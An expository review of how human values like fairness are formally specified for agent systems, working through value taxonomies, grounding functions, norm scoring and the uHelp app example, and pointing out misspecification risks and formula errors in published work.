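# How human values are specified for agent systems, by hand and automatically

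## What an agent needs in order to work with a human value

Value alignment is the problem of building AI systems whose behaviour fits human values. One approach gives the system an explicit definition of each value, such as fairness or privacy, so that a program can calculate how far an action or outcome serves it. Such definitions are hard to get. People use the word "fairness" without trouble even though its meaning varies from place to place, but a program needs something it can count or test.

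The phone app uHelp, for example, lets people find help among those they know, such as someone to cover a shift tomorrow or lend chairs for a party. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, recount how fairness came up in design meetings with possible users. The software could not use the word on its own, because a log of requests, offers and finished tasks does not record whether anything is fair. A group of single parents in Barcelona then explained that they meant members should not keep asking for help without ever offering any. An engineer can write that as a comparison between the number of requests and the number of offers a member makes, which the software can check.

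Later the developers considered the app for a community of volunteers who support older people. Fairness mattered there too, but the single parents' version of it was wrong for this group, because the older members were supposed to ask for help freely without volunteering in return. Fairness here meant that no volunteer should do much more of the work than the others.

The bare word "fairness" is a *value label*. The rule about requests and offers, once it is precise enough for a computer to assess a situation by it, is *value semantics*. *Grounding* is the step from the label to something measurable, and a *grounding function* returns how well a state, an action or a whole course of events serves the value. (Osman and d'Inverno arrange labels and semantics in a *value taxonomy*, a graph that runs from general concepts down to checkable conditions, which they call property nodes.)

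An *agent* is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses what to do, including people and programs. uHelp and its members form a *multiagent system*, in which several agents interact. Designers usually govern such systems with *norms*, rules that permit, require or forbid some behaviour. For instance, uHelp might bar members from posting a request while their requests outnumber their offers. A value is the standard people use to judge whether such a norm is good. *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) describes an approach that scores a norm by how far it promotes a value in the states of the world that follow. For gender equality, the score might come from the pay gap, since the label "equality" alone gives no way to calculate one.

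### What psychologists mean by a value

Most computer scientists who specify values for agents start from the work of the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. He identifies ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle, where neighbours such as power and achievement tend to go together and values far apart conflict. For example, someone pursuing personal success will often neglect people who need help. Schwartz reports support for this structure in samples from 67 nations. Local researchers in 18 countries also added values they thought his survey had missed, but the analysis revealed no eleventh basic value.

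Rohan (2000), in *A Rose by Any Name?*, called inconsistent definition of values "epidemic" in psychology. Her review also distinguishes a person's own value system from what that person believes other people value, and both of these from the values a group endorses. She noted that nobody had settled whether a group's priorities are the average of its members' priorities or whatever its leaders believe them to be.

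Osman and d'Inverno reviewed ten definitions from this literature and kept what most of them share. Values guide behaviour, some matter more than others, and both individuals and groups hold them. They left open whether a value is a belief, a principle or a conviction, and postponed the link to emotion, although Schwartz counts it among the defining features of values. They declined to adopt his ten values as a fixed list, arguing that new technologies bring new values and that fire departments in Costa Rica and Catalonia, in their own fieldwork, held quite different ones.

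Schwartz's ten headings are too general for an engineer to compute with, even if the firefighters' values all fit under them. He could argue that they do, and his results from the 18 countries give him some support. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, consider his theory a good starting point but find its values too abstract to link directly to behaviour. In their example, one person defends a polluting factory because its jobs are good for the community, and another opposes it because its pollution is bad for the community. Both are arguing from the same value. In Schwartz's account, generality is what distinguishes a value from a norm or an attitude, so any value will have this problem until someone adds the particulars.

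### From single values to a value system

People hold many values at once, and they trade them off. A *value system* is the set of values that a person or group holds, together with their relative importance. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a compact formal version. Call a course of events τ. For each value *v* there is a function A_v(τ) that returns how well τ serves that value, and each agent *j* has a weight for each value. The agent's overall assessment of τ is the weighted sum

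A_j(τ) = w₁·A₁(τ) + w₂·A₂(τ) + … + w_m·A_m(τ)

and the agent ranks one course of events above another when its sum is higher.

The paper defines a value system as *based on* a grounding. For a hypothetical example of why this matters, suppose a uHelp community gives fairness a weight of 0.7 and getting help quickly a weight of 0.3, and has to choose between two ways of running the app.

| What "fairness" measures | Option | Fairness | Speed | Weighted sum |
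| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests against offers | A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Requests against offers | B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Even workload among volunteers | A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| Even workload among volunteers | B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.83 |

The community should choose A under the first meaning of fairness and B under the second, even though its priorities are the same in both cases. Swapping the two weights under the first meaning also leads to B (0.78 against 0.55). So a designer cannot tell which option to build just from a survey showing that fairness is a community's top value.

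### Value-aware agents

Osman defines a value-aware AI system as one that identifies and understands the value system of a person or group, abides by it, and explains its own and others' behaviour in terms of it. She offers this definition as a research plan.

An agent needs a specification of what a value means before it can compute how well an action aligns with that value. Osman and colleagues are working with Hospital del Mar in Barcelona on a system that gives doctors feedback on how their possible actions fit the four standard principles of medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm), autonomy and justice. The system computes alignment from an action's likely outcomes and the semantics of each value. If comfort mattered most, an action that leaves the patient in pain would be rated poorly aligned, but only because a person or an algorithm had already specified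 how a patient's recorded state relates to comfort.

An agent also needs a formal representation of a value to explain its judgments. To explain why a schedule is unfair, rather than just label it unfair, a program could say that one volunteer did eleven of the last twenty tasks. It can do this only if its definition of fairness refers to the distribution of tasks. Osman concedes that research on value-based explanation is underdeveloped, and she intends to build it on the same formal representation of values.

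The argument that an agent needs a definition of a value is a bit weaker for abiding by the value than for explaining it. A program that copies the decisions of considerate people might behave fairly without containing any definition of fairness. But it could not work out how fair a proposed norm would be, or tell a member which standard it had applied.

### The separate jobs

"Identify and understand" covers several pieces of work, and progress on one of them often brings none on the next.

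- **Identifying** the values that matter to these people in this setting. In uHelp, fairness emerged from talking to users. At Hospital del Mar the institution supplied the four principles in advance, and the doctors then raised others, including pain control and cost efficiency.
- **Relating** them to each other. Reciprocity is one kind of fairness, and equal treatment may fall under both equality and social justice.
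- **Grounding** each one. This is difficult even where the value sounds numerical already. Osman points out that income inequality alone has the Gini index, the Palma ratio, the Theil index and many other formulas. The Gini index takes in the whole distribution of incomes, while the Palma ratio compares the share of the richest tenth with that of the poorest four-tenths, so a policy that moves money around within the middle can change one and leave the other where it was.
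- **Weighing** them. Three doctors at the hospital agreed on an order: justice, then non-maleficence, then autonomy, then beneficence. When the members of a group disagree, someone also has to combine their weights.
- **Checking** that the result matches what people meant. The failure to look for here is *misspecification*, a formal definition that departs from the meaning people had in mind.

Osman and d'Inverno call the first of these *value identification* and group the next three as *value representation*. Tzeng and Dignum cite a different scheme, by Liscio and colleagues, that splits "value inference" into identifying values, estimating each person's value system and aggregating the results across people. That scheme has no separate step for grounding.

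This grounding is missing from other work too. *On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (2019) criticised most AI work for treating values as abstract entities, usually with a preference ordering and little else. Osman and d'Inverno made much the same criticism in 2024 of methods that extract values from text, which typically end with a list of headings, and Osman repeated it in 2025 for the field as a whole. Work such as the 2026 paper on societies addresses this criticism by building the grounding into the definition of a value system.

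### Who does the work

Osman and d'Inverno distinguish three ways to identify and represent values. In an *offline* approach, the people concerned state and specify their values themselves. In an *online* approach, machine learning identifies the values, and possibly specifies them, from what people write or do. In a *mixed* approach, people and algorithms identify and specify the values together.

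Offline work has the advantage that people are the authority on what they care about, but it asks a lot of them. Schwartz (2022) observes that values rarely influence everyday decisions consciously, and that people become aware of them mainly when an action would serve one cherished value and damage another. A user who has never faced such a conflict may have little to report. Osman and d'Inverno found the hospital doctors ready to name, relate and rank values, but they doubt that users of an app like uHelp will generally have the time, willingness or skill. Even in offline work, stakeholders agree on concepts, such as what fairness should mean, and then engineers, who are usually different people, write the conditions that the software checks.

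Online methods don't require meetings, but most of them start with a predefined list of values, often Schwartz's, and look for signs of those values in tweets or product reviews. Osman and d'Inverno object that the list may not suit the setting and cannot change over time. They prefer a mixed approach in which the software proposes a value system based on past interactions and people approve or correct it. They insist that whatever the software learns must represent what matters to the human stakeholders, which is a reason to let those stakeholders reject it.

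The three approaches can also be combined, with each used for a different job. A community might name its values in a meeting, have engineers ground them, and use an algorithm to estimate their weights from behaviour.

### Values that nobody names

All of the above is what Tzeng and Dignum call the *explicit* approach, in which designers translate values into a structure that a program can process, such as logical rules or a utility function (a formula that gives each outcome a score). The *implicit* approach, familiar from large language models, relies on patterns in data instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training then pushes the language model towards answers with a high predicted score. The procedure records only which answers the raters chose, although they may well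 have chosen them out of concern for values such as honesty or kindness.

A method is explicit if it represents each value separately under its own label, and implicit if it combines everything into one score or one pattern of behaviour. An algorithm can learn one function for fairness and another for speed, and the result is explicit even though no person wrote the formulas. This distinction is separate from the one between offline and online.

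The folding loses information. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues this about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from a person's behaviour the reward the person seems to be pursuing. Human values are hierarchical, with some things valued for the sake of others, and a single reward function flattens that hierarchy. It records that a person values an outcome but not why. In uHelp, for example, a member who turns down a request may be protecting an evening with the children or may think that somebody else should take a turn, and one score for "declined" covers both reasons. A designer who wanted to change a norm would need to know which reason applied.

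Researchers have to reconstruct after the fact which values an implicit method has picked up. *Value Imprint* (2024) built a taxonomy of values from philosophy and ethics, then trained a classifier on it to audit the datasets used in human-feedback training. *Values in the Wild* (2025) identified 3,307 distinct values that the language model Claude expressed in real conversations, including "logical coherence" and "strategic thinking", which few existing frameworks of human values contain. This list is far richer than a design meeting would produce, but it consists of labels, and a label is not enough to compute whether a new action serves the value.

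The explicit approach also has drawbacks, which Tzeng and Dignum acknowledge. Rules are transparent and consistent, but values depend on context, so a faithful set of rules has to list every relevant condition and fix in advance which value takes priority in each conflict. Utility functions handle trade-offs better but need just as many exceptions. They also have to account for behaviour over time. Someone who cares about the environment may drive to work in a storm and make up for it by leaving the car at home at the weekend, and a formula that scores each trip separately will misrepresent that person's values. Tzeng and Dignum think the effort is unnecessary for some machines, such as robot vacuum cleaners. Where it is worthwhile, somebody still has to turn the value's label into a condition that the software can test, and at present engineers mostly do this by hand.

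## Writing a value's meaning by hand, step by step

*A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) sets out a procedure for doing this by hand. People name a value, split it into narrower concepts, attach conditions that a program can check, and say how much each condition matters. A program then calculates how well a behaviour serves the value. The paper's worked example is uHelp. The discussions with the single parents and the older people's community were real, but the importance and satisfaction scores are illustrative.

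### Naming the value and splitting it up

Once people have named a value, they have to say what it means in their setting. The single parents' version of fairness, balanced give and take, is a kind of reciprocity. The older people's community wanted an even division of labour among the volunteers, which is a kind of fair treatment. Osman and d'Inverno then added a concept that neither community had specified, fair reward, because some tasks are more demanding than others. The result looks like this:

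- fairness
  - reciprocity
    - balanced give and take
      - p₁: requests for help compared with offers of help
      - p₂: requests for help compared with times chosen to help
  - fair treatment
    - balanced division of labour
      - p₃: tasks spread evenly over the volunteers
    - fair reward (no condition yet)

Formally, a value taxonomy is a triple V = (N, E, I).

- **N** is the set of nodes. A label node carries only a name, such as "reciprocity". A property node carries a condition that a program can verify in a given state of the world.
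- **E** is the set of arrows from parent nodes to child nodes, where the parent is always the more general concept.
- **I** is the importance function. It gives a node a number or marks its importance as undefined.

The arrows must not form a loop, but a node can have two parents. For example, "equal treatment" can fall under both equality and social justice.

Property nodes must be leaves, so no arrow (n_p, n_c) in E starts from a property node. In their longer paper, Osman and d'Inverno argue that it would be odd for a concrete condition about request counts to be more general than an abstract concept. They add that one condition could in principle sit above another, but a program would then have to check that the upper one covers every case of the lower one. Engineers would also have to decide whether a condition's depth in the graph affects its weight in the final score. They adopt the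 rule for simplicity and expect that later work may relax it.

A leaf doesn't have to be a property node. Fair reward, for example, is a leaf with only a label, so it doesn't affect any score until someone writes a condition for it.

### Writing the conditions

Up to this point the users can do most of the work. Osman and d'Inverno give the next job, writing the conditions, to engineers.

An engineer can turn the single parents' complaint about one-sided members into p₁, which compares a member's requests with their offers, or into p₂, which compares requests with the number of times somebody chose that member to help. Both fit what the parents said. They differ for a member who offers every week and never gets picked. Under p₂ the app would stop that person from asking for help, although nobody would call them greedy. Osman and d'Inverno imagine a community that starts with p₂, runs into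 this problem and adds p₁ to fix it. (They write p₁ as requests divided by offers being greater than 1, which has the inequality backwards.)

The condition for an even division of labour is

p₃: difference(D, U) < ε

where D is the actual distribution of tasks over volunteers, U is the uniform distribution in which everyone does the same amount, and ε is the largest difference that still counts as fair. To get a degree of satisfaction instead of a yes or no, write Δ for the difference and use

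- 1 − Δ/ε, if Δ is below ε
- −(Δ − ε) / (max Δ − ε), otherwise.

The score is 1 for perfectly equal loads, 0 at the threshold and −1 at the worst possible difference.

For a made-up case, suppose four volunteers share twenty tasks and do 8, 5, 4 and 3 of them. Let Δ be the share of tasks that would have to change hands to make the loads equal. Three of the twenty would have to move, so Δ = 0.15. If one person did everything, fifteen would have to move, so max Δ = 0.75. The same month of volunteering then gets these scores:

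| Threshold ε | Satisfaction of p₃ |
| --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | −0.08 |

The choice of distance also matters. Osman and d'Inverno suggest either the earth mover's distance, of which "tasks that change hands" is a simple case, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory. The latter gives a difference of about 0.067 for the same four volunteers, so with ε at 0.2 the satisfaction rises from 0.25 to 0.67. The engineer will have to choose the distance without the volunteers, who might have a view on whether a split of 8, 5, 4 and 3 is fair but are unlikely to have one on the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

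Conditions can also be about actions themselves. An engineer can write that lying is never acceptable, whatever the consequences, provided the logic can express permission and prohibition. The model lets the engineer choose the logic, so it does not require judging behaviour only by its results.

### Saying how much each part matters

The communities decide how important each node is. Schwartz asked people to rate each value on a scale from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Osman and d'Inverno use −1 to 1, so that people can oppose a value to different degrees. Stakeholders who dislike numbers can rank the nodes instead, and a program can convert the ranking into numbers.

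Each community gets its own copy of the general taxonomy with its own importances, which Osman and d'Inverno call a context-based taxonomy. Nodes that a community has no use for stay in its copy with an importance of zero. The older people's community sets p₁ and p₂ to 0 and p₃ to 0.9. The single parents, who had never thought about workloads, then look at the enlarged taxonomy, like what the other community added, and revise their own importances to 0.8 for p₁, 0 for p₂ and 0.7 for p₃. This second round is imagined, but it shows how keeping everyone's meanings in one graph lets a community adopt a definition that another community wrote.

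### Why importance travels upward as an average

Asking people to rate every node is usually too much, so a program fills in the missing ratings. To do this, the program needs a rule that connects a parent's importance to its children's. Osman and d'Inverno call a taxonomy *coherent* when every parent's importance is an aggregation of its children's importances, and they want the aggregation function A to have three properties.

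- **Symmetry:** the order of the children makes no difference.
- **Idempotence:** if all the children have the same importance *i*, the parent has importance *i* too.
- **Monotonicity:** raising a child's importance never lowers the parent's.

Idempotence and monotonicity together keep the parent's importance between the lowest importance among its children, *m*, and the highest, *M*. Replacing every child's importance with *m* cannot raise the result, because A is monotone, and gives exactly *m*, because A is idempotent. The original result was therefore at least *m*. The same argument with *M* shows it was at most *M*. Osman and d'Inverno cite a known result that a symmetric and monotone function that stays within these bounds is an averaging operator.

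This rules out adding importances up, since two children at 0.5 would give a parent at 1. Symmetry also rules out fixed weights that count one child more than another. So a community that considers reciprocity the most important part of fairness has to raise the importance of reciprocity itself, because it can't express that view through the aggregation rule. The arithmetic mean, the median and the maximum all satisfy the three properties. Osman and d'Inverno leave the choice to whoever implements the model and use the mean in their example.

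The program can also work downward, from a parent's importance to a child's. If fairness has importance 0.6 and reciprocity 0.8, fair treatment must be 0.4, because the parent's importance is the mean of its children's. If people have rated a parent and all its children, and the parent's rating isn't that mean, the program reports an error and stops, and somebody has to revise a rating. If people rate fairness at 0.9 and reciprocity at 0.5, fair treatment would have to be 1.3, which is off the scale, and the published pseudocode doesn't check for this.

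### Propagating the single parents' numbers

The single parents' importances of 0.8, 0 and 0.7 give different results depending on whether the program removes the zero-importance branches before or after averaging.

| Node | Average over the whole graph | Remove zero branches, then average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced give and take | (0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Reciprocity | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Balanced division of labour | 0.7 | 0.7 |
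| Fair treatment | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fairness | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Osman and d'Inverno describe the upper nodes as inheriting the importance of the property nodes, which fits removing the irrelevant branches first. But the algorithms in their longer paper propagate importance over the whole graph and cut those branches afterwards, to make the picture easier to read. The results differ more for the older people's community. Its one relevant condition has importance 0.9, and according to the description, every node above it should also have 0.9. Averaging over the whole graph instead gives fairness 0.45, because reciprocity counts as zero, so a community that cares a great deal about one sense of fairness would appear lukewarm about fairness overall.

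The average seems to fail because it treats the child nodes as parts of the parent node, when some of them are rival definitions of it. Rejecting p₂ as a measure of give and take is not a reason to care half as much about give and take. Taking the maximum over the child nodes instead of the mean would avoid this problem, and it satisfies all three properties. It would give 0.8 for the single parents and 0.9 for the older people's community.

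When the algorithm runs on the whole graph, it also gives fair reward an importance of 0.7, copied from the node next to it, though no one in the community has mentioned rewards.

### From importance to an alignment score

The last step scores the behaviour of some entity *e*, which might be a person, a program or a whole community. Write sd(e, p) for how far that behaviour satisfies condition *p*. The alignment formula multiplies each condition's satisfaction by its importance, adds up the products and divides by the number of conditions:

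A(e, V) = Σ I(p) · sd(e, p) / (number of property nodes)

In the paper's example a community has rules that spread tasks very evenly, but its incentives to volunteer work only moderately well. Satisfaction is 0.5 for p₁ and 0.9 for p₃, and p₁ matters twice as much, with an importance of 1 against 0.5. So the alignment with fairness is

(1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475

Osman and d'Inverno call this a weighted average, but a weighted average usually divides by the sum of the weights, which gives 0.95 / 1.5 = 0.633.

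Even the 2 in the denominator is debatable. The example leaves out p₂, which the single parents gave an importance of zero. But the definition of a context-based taxonomy keeps every node of the general one, and removing branches is an optional step for display. If p₂ is counted, there are three conditions and the score falls to 0.95 / 3 = 0.317.

| Divide by | Alignment |
| --- | --- |
| All three conditions | 0.317 |
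| The two conditions that matter | 0.475 |
| The sum of the weights | 0.633 |

Dividing by the sum of the weights prevents an irrelevant condition from changing the score. It also gives 1 to a community that satisfies everything perfectly, where the published formula would give 0.75. But it fails when people oppose some values, since importances of 1 and −1 add up to zero. An engineer who plans to add scores across several values may also prefer the published formula, because it limits how much conditions that people care little about can contribute.

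All three denominators give the same ranking of two policies for a given community, because each divides the same sum by a constant. The choice of denominator matters when comparing communities with different importances or setting a pass mark. With a pass mark of 0.5, this community fails under the published formula and passes under the usual weighted average.

Some aggregations change the ranking of policies too. Suppose another policy would satisfy p₁ to 0.65 and p₃ to 0.55. It scores 0.4625 by the published formula, slightly worse than the current policy's 0.475. Judged by its weakest condition, it is better, at 0.55 against 0.5. Averaging assumes that an even workload can make up for poor reciprocity. The single parents may disagree, and the procedure has no step for asking them. The longer paper mentions another option, which multiplies each condition's contribution by the number of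 paths that lead to it, so a condition under two concepts counts twice.

All of these formulas need the satisfaction scores as input. The app's records may be enough to score past behaviour. Scoring a proposed rule requires a model of how members will behave under it, which Osman and d'Inverno assume is available.

None of the formulas uses the importance of a label node. Osman and d'Inverno anticipate the objection that a machine could work with the property nodes alone, and reply that the upper levels are for people, who need to see how "requests against offers" relates to fairness before they can argue about whether it suits a new community. That seems right, but when a community rates the conditions directly, as both uHelp communities do, the numbers on the upper nodes inform discussion without affecting the score.

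### Values as equations over future states

An earlier paper, *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021), does not use the taxonomy. It defines a value as a preference between states of the world. For example, someone who values equality between men and women prefers a state in which both earn the same to one in which women earn less.

The world is a set of states, a set of actions, and the transitions between states that those actions cause. The function Prf(s, s′) returns a number from −1 to 1 for how much an agent α prefers state s′ to state s with respect to a value *v*. It should depend only on properties relevant to the value. For equality, these might include equal salaries and equal parental leave, but not whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000.

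Norms come in as changes to the transitions. Without taxes, receiving a salary leads to a state in which a person has the whole salary. A norm that imposes a 20% tax changes where that action leads, and the person ends up with 80% of it. To find out how well a norm fits a value, a program follows the possible paths through the world with the norm in force and averages the preference over every step. There are usually too many paths to follow them all, so Sierra and colleagues suggest a random sample of *x* paths, each *l* steps long:

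alignment = (sum of Prf over every step of every sampled path) / (x · l)

Subtracting one norm's alignment from another's shows which of them serves the value better.

This spares the engineer from judging the norm's effect directly. In uHelp, the program would calculate from the states that follow whether barring members with too many requests makes the community fairer. But somebody still has to build the simulated world and write Prf. Sierra and colleagues say that Prf must depend on how far the relevant properties hold in each state, but they leave both the way to measure this and the function itself to future work. Their formula also treats all transitions as equally likely, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

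A natural option for Prf is to score each state from 0 to 1 and subtract the old score from the new one. When Prf is averaged over a path, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the last score minus the first, divided by the number of steps. A community whose volunteers had a miserable spring and recovered by summer therefore gets the same alignment as one in which nothing went wrong. Sierra and colleagues note that some people may prefer steady improvement to ups and downs, and they suggest looking at the variance as well.

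In *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2021) search for the norms that score best, instead of scoring norms that someone has already written. Their example is a simulated society of 200 agents, ten of whom try to evade taxes. Agents start with a random wealth between 0 and 100 and are divided into five equal groups, from poorest to richest. At each step they pay tax, and the authorities catch and fine some of the evaders. The common fund grows by 5% and is then returned to the agents.

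Four norms govern this society, and between them they have twelve adjustable numbers:

- a tax rate for each of the five groups
- the share of the fund that each group gets back, with the five shares adding up to 1
- the probability of catching an evader, which can be at most one half
- the extra fine for those caught.

A genetic algorithm looks for the best settings. It starts with a population of random candidates, combines the most promising ones, makes small random changes and repeats. The engineer supplies the norms' general form and one equation per value, but doesn't have to choose settings such as the tax rate.

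Montes and Sierra model equality and fairness, and they judge the society by its final state alone, regardless of how it got there. Each equation has to return a number between −1 and 1. Equality is fairly easy to write this way. The Gini index G is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and close to 1 when one person has nearly all of it, so an engineer can use

equality = 1 − 2G

Fairness first needs a decision about what it concerns. It could be the tax rates, the way the fund is shared out or the treatment of evaders. If it means that evaders should end up worse off, one option is to let P be the fraction of evaders who finish in the poorest group and write

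fairness = 2P − 1

With eight of the ten evaders in the poorest group, the score is 0.6. If evasion had no effect on anyone's wealth, about one evader in five would land in the poorest group by chance, and the society would score −0.6, so zero is not a neutral score. The formula also ignores how honest taxpayers fare. It doesn't measure whether people with equal incomes pay equal tax, which is one possible meaning of fairness.

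Montes and Sierra picked these two values because they are uncorrelated and require different tax policies. They also provide tools for examining the results. One adapts the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit among the members of a team, to measure how much each norm contributes to the alignment. Another measures how far a single set of norms can serve several values at once.

The search saves a lot of work after the equations are written, but it makes errors in them more harmful. A person who applies a crude definition of fairness by hand may notice when the result is absurd, whereas the algorithm keeps searching for the highest-scoring settings. The simulation is also simple, with agents that do not reason about whether to obey a norm, and Montes and Sierra say that it is not a reliable substitute for a real tax code.

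### Scoring norms directly

In a third form, people judge the norms themselves. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017) uses a function val(n) that lists the moral values each norm *n* supports. A norm supports a value if it aims at a goal that promotes that value. Each value has a utility that reflects how strongly people prefer it. To score a set of norms, a program goes through them one at a time and adds the utilities of all the values each one supports.

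Suppose uHelp gives fairness a utility of 2 and quick help a utility of 1. A norm that bars users from posting while their requests exceed their offers supports fairness, and a norm that assigns each task to the first volunteer who replies supports quick help. The two norms together score 3. The engineer has not written any conditions or run any simulations, and a group of users could fill in the list themselves.

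The drawback is that the formal model doesn't record the reasons for each entry, so it can't help users settle a disagreement about whether the first norm supports fairness. It also can't record harm, because val(n) lists only the values a norm supports. For example, assigning tasks to whoever replies first probably loads the work onto a few people who are always on their phones, but val(n) can't show this. And since every norm supports at least one value, adding a norm always raises the score. The method therefore depends on other checks to rule out bad combinations, and it chooses only among the sets of norms that pass them.

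Norm promotion functions address part of this. They specify whether a norm promotes or demotes a value and, in some versions, by how much, so the first-reply norm could get a positive number for quick help and a negative one for fairness. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (2023) observes that researchers often use such functions without defining them mathematically. Sierra and colleagues had similarly criticized earlier work on choosing norms for taking each norm's support for a value as given. The 2023 paper starts from actions, using a value judgment function to relate them to values, and then bases its assessment of norms on those judgments. People may find it easier to judge an action, such as refusing a request from someone who never helps, than a rule in the abstract.

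They still have to make a judgement for every combination of norm and value. Five norms and four values need twenty entries, and each new norm adds four more. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* describes the approach of Sierra and colleagues as an exception to the lack of definitions, because that approach derives a norm's alignment from preferences over states. An engineer could therefore fill in the entries by simulation, using p₁ and p₃ to score the states. The engineer would then have to write one condition per value and a model of how the members behave, instead of making twenty judgements about norms.

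## Why hand-written value definitions do not scale

A value-aware system can't do much until somebody has defined its values, so slow definitions delay the rest of the work. Osman and d'Inverno say that defining values by hand takes "significant effort from humans", and several problems contribute to this.

### The definitions multiply

In the worst case, a system needs a definition for every combination of value, setting and holder (the person or group whose value it is). Defining fairness alone for two uHelp communities took three conditions. The doctors at Hospital del Mar recognised seven values, and if each also took three conditions, that one hospital would need 21.

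Some numbers in a definition also apply to only one setting. To put satisfaction on a fixed scale, an engineer has to choose the maximum ratio of requests to offers, or the maximum unevenness in workload. Osman and d'Inverno consider these maxima specific to each context, so a community that borrows a formula may still need to reset its constants. They define a context as a set of properties that hold at the time. Ten yes-or-no properties can combine in 1,024 ways, and someone has to work out which combinations change what fairness means, even though most won't.

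The number of taxonomies also grows with the number of people whose values are represented. In Osman and d'Inverno's model, each member of a community can have one taxonomy for their own values and another for their beliefs about each other member's values. A community of 30 could then have 30 taxonomies of the first kind and 870 of the second. Most of these would probably share the same conditions and differ only in the importances, which are easier to collect than formulas. But people can also disagree about what a value means, and *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, a position paper on how to build values into software, allows every agent its own version.

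The list of values has no obvious end. *Values in the Wild* counted 2,483 distinct values that people stated in conversations with Claude. It counted the values in Claude's replies separately and sorted those into 266 clusters, then 26, and finally five domains such as "social" and "practical". Five definitions would be manageable, but nobody could write a checkable condition for a domain as broad as "social". Each application will need only a small part of such a list, but that part will differ between applications.

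The main argument against this calculation is that communities can reuse each other's definitions. When the single parents adopt the older people's condition about even workloads, no engineer has to write it again. The engineers' work then grows with the number of distinct meanings, which may be much smaller than the number of communities. If the tenth community to join uHelp finds nearly everything it needs in the shared taxonomy, manual definition could scale quite well. Osman and d'Inverno expect new meanings to keep appearing, and the second community they talked to did need a new one, but two communities are too few to tell whether later ones would need fewer.

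### The people who know the value can't write the formula

Users may lack the time, willingness or ability to define a value, and these obstacles need different remedies. Paying people to attend a workshop gives them time but doesn't teach them logic. A simpler form helps people who lack the ability, but someone who opened uHelp to borrow chairs may not want to fill in any form. Osman adds that stakeholders find it hard even to identify and articulate the values relevant to them.

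The hospital doctors had none of these problems naming and ranking values. Their profession had already agreed on four principles, which gave them a shared vocabulary that members of a neighbourhood app don't have. But even the doctors did not supply formulas, so Osman and her colleagues are trying to learn them from doctors' judgements of patient cases.

Engineers can write a condition in logic, but they know what the value means only from what stakeholders told them. As a result, neither side can fully check the translation from value to logic. Many of the single parents couldn't read p₁, even though they can say whether a particular member is behaving fairly, and the engineer who can read it has to guess about any case the parents didn't mention.

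This makes *misspecification* hard to detect. The software runs normally and returns a number whether or not the definition matches what people meant.

### One label, several formulas

An engineer can misspecify a value without making any mistake, by picking a respectable formula that measures something slightly different from what people had in mind. Income equality is a good example because economists have already formalized it, and the engineer only has to choose among their measures.

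Take ten people whose incomes add up to 100:

- **Distribution A:** four people earn 5, five earn 10 and one earns 30.
- **Distribution B:** seven people earn 5, one earns 15 and two earn 25.

The Gini index equals the average income gap between two people picked at random, allowing the same person twice, divided by twice the mean income. Twice the mean is 20 in both A and B. The average gap is 6 in A and 7.4 in B, so the Gini index is 0.30 for A and 0.37 for B.

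The Palma ratio here depends only on the incomes of the richest person and the poorest four. The poorest four earn a total of 20 in both cases, and the richest person earns 30 in A and 25 in B, so the ratio is 1.5 in A and 1.25 in B.

| Measure (lower is more equal) | A | B | More equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gini index | 0.30 | 0.37 | A |
| Palma ratio | 1.50 | 1.25 | B |

The measures rank A and B differently because the Palma ratio leaves out the five people in between, while the Gini index includes them. Three of those five earn 10 in A but only 5 in B, and a fourth earns 10 in A but 25 in B. Among people who would call their concern "equality", those who worry about one very rich person pulling away from the poor should prefer B, and those who worry about how many people are on the lowest income should prefer A.

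Counting how many formulas give the same ranking doesn't show which one to use. The Theil index, which Osman also mentions, is about 0.19 for A and 0.28 for B, so it ranks B as more unequal, as Gini does. Palma can still be right for a community whose complaint is about the person at the top.

The choice of inequality measure matters most when a program searches for the best norms. Montes and Sierra's equality score, one minus twice the Gini index, is 0.4 for A and 0.26 for B. A search that used this score would rank tax rates that lead to A above those that lead to B, while a search based on the Palma ratio would do the reverse. The people living under those rates might never learn that an engineer chose the measure.

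### How a wrong formula gets through

Sometimes the formula is just wrong, like the backwards inequality in p₁. Osman and d'Inverno describe fairness in a mutual aid community as not asking for more help than one volunteers, but the condition in the published conference version of their framework is

requests / offers > 1

The satisfaction score has the same reversal. If R is the ratio of requests to offers, the score is

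- (R − 1) / (max R − 1), if R is above 1
- R − 1, otherwise.

Set the maximum ratio at 5 and compare two members:

| Member | R | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 requests, 2 offers | 3 | (3 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.5 |
| 2 requests, 6 offers | 1/3 | 1/3 − 1 = −0.67 |

If uHelp barred members with negative scores from posting, it would bar the generous member and let the greedy one keep posting. Dividing offers by requests instead would fix this by swapping the two scores. The longer paper repeats the incorrect formula.

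The error is easy to miss because Osman and d'Inverno describe the formula accurately in the text next to it, where they write that a larger ratio means higher satisfaction. A reader can notice the error only by comparing the formula with the definition of fairness several pages earlier.

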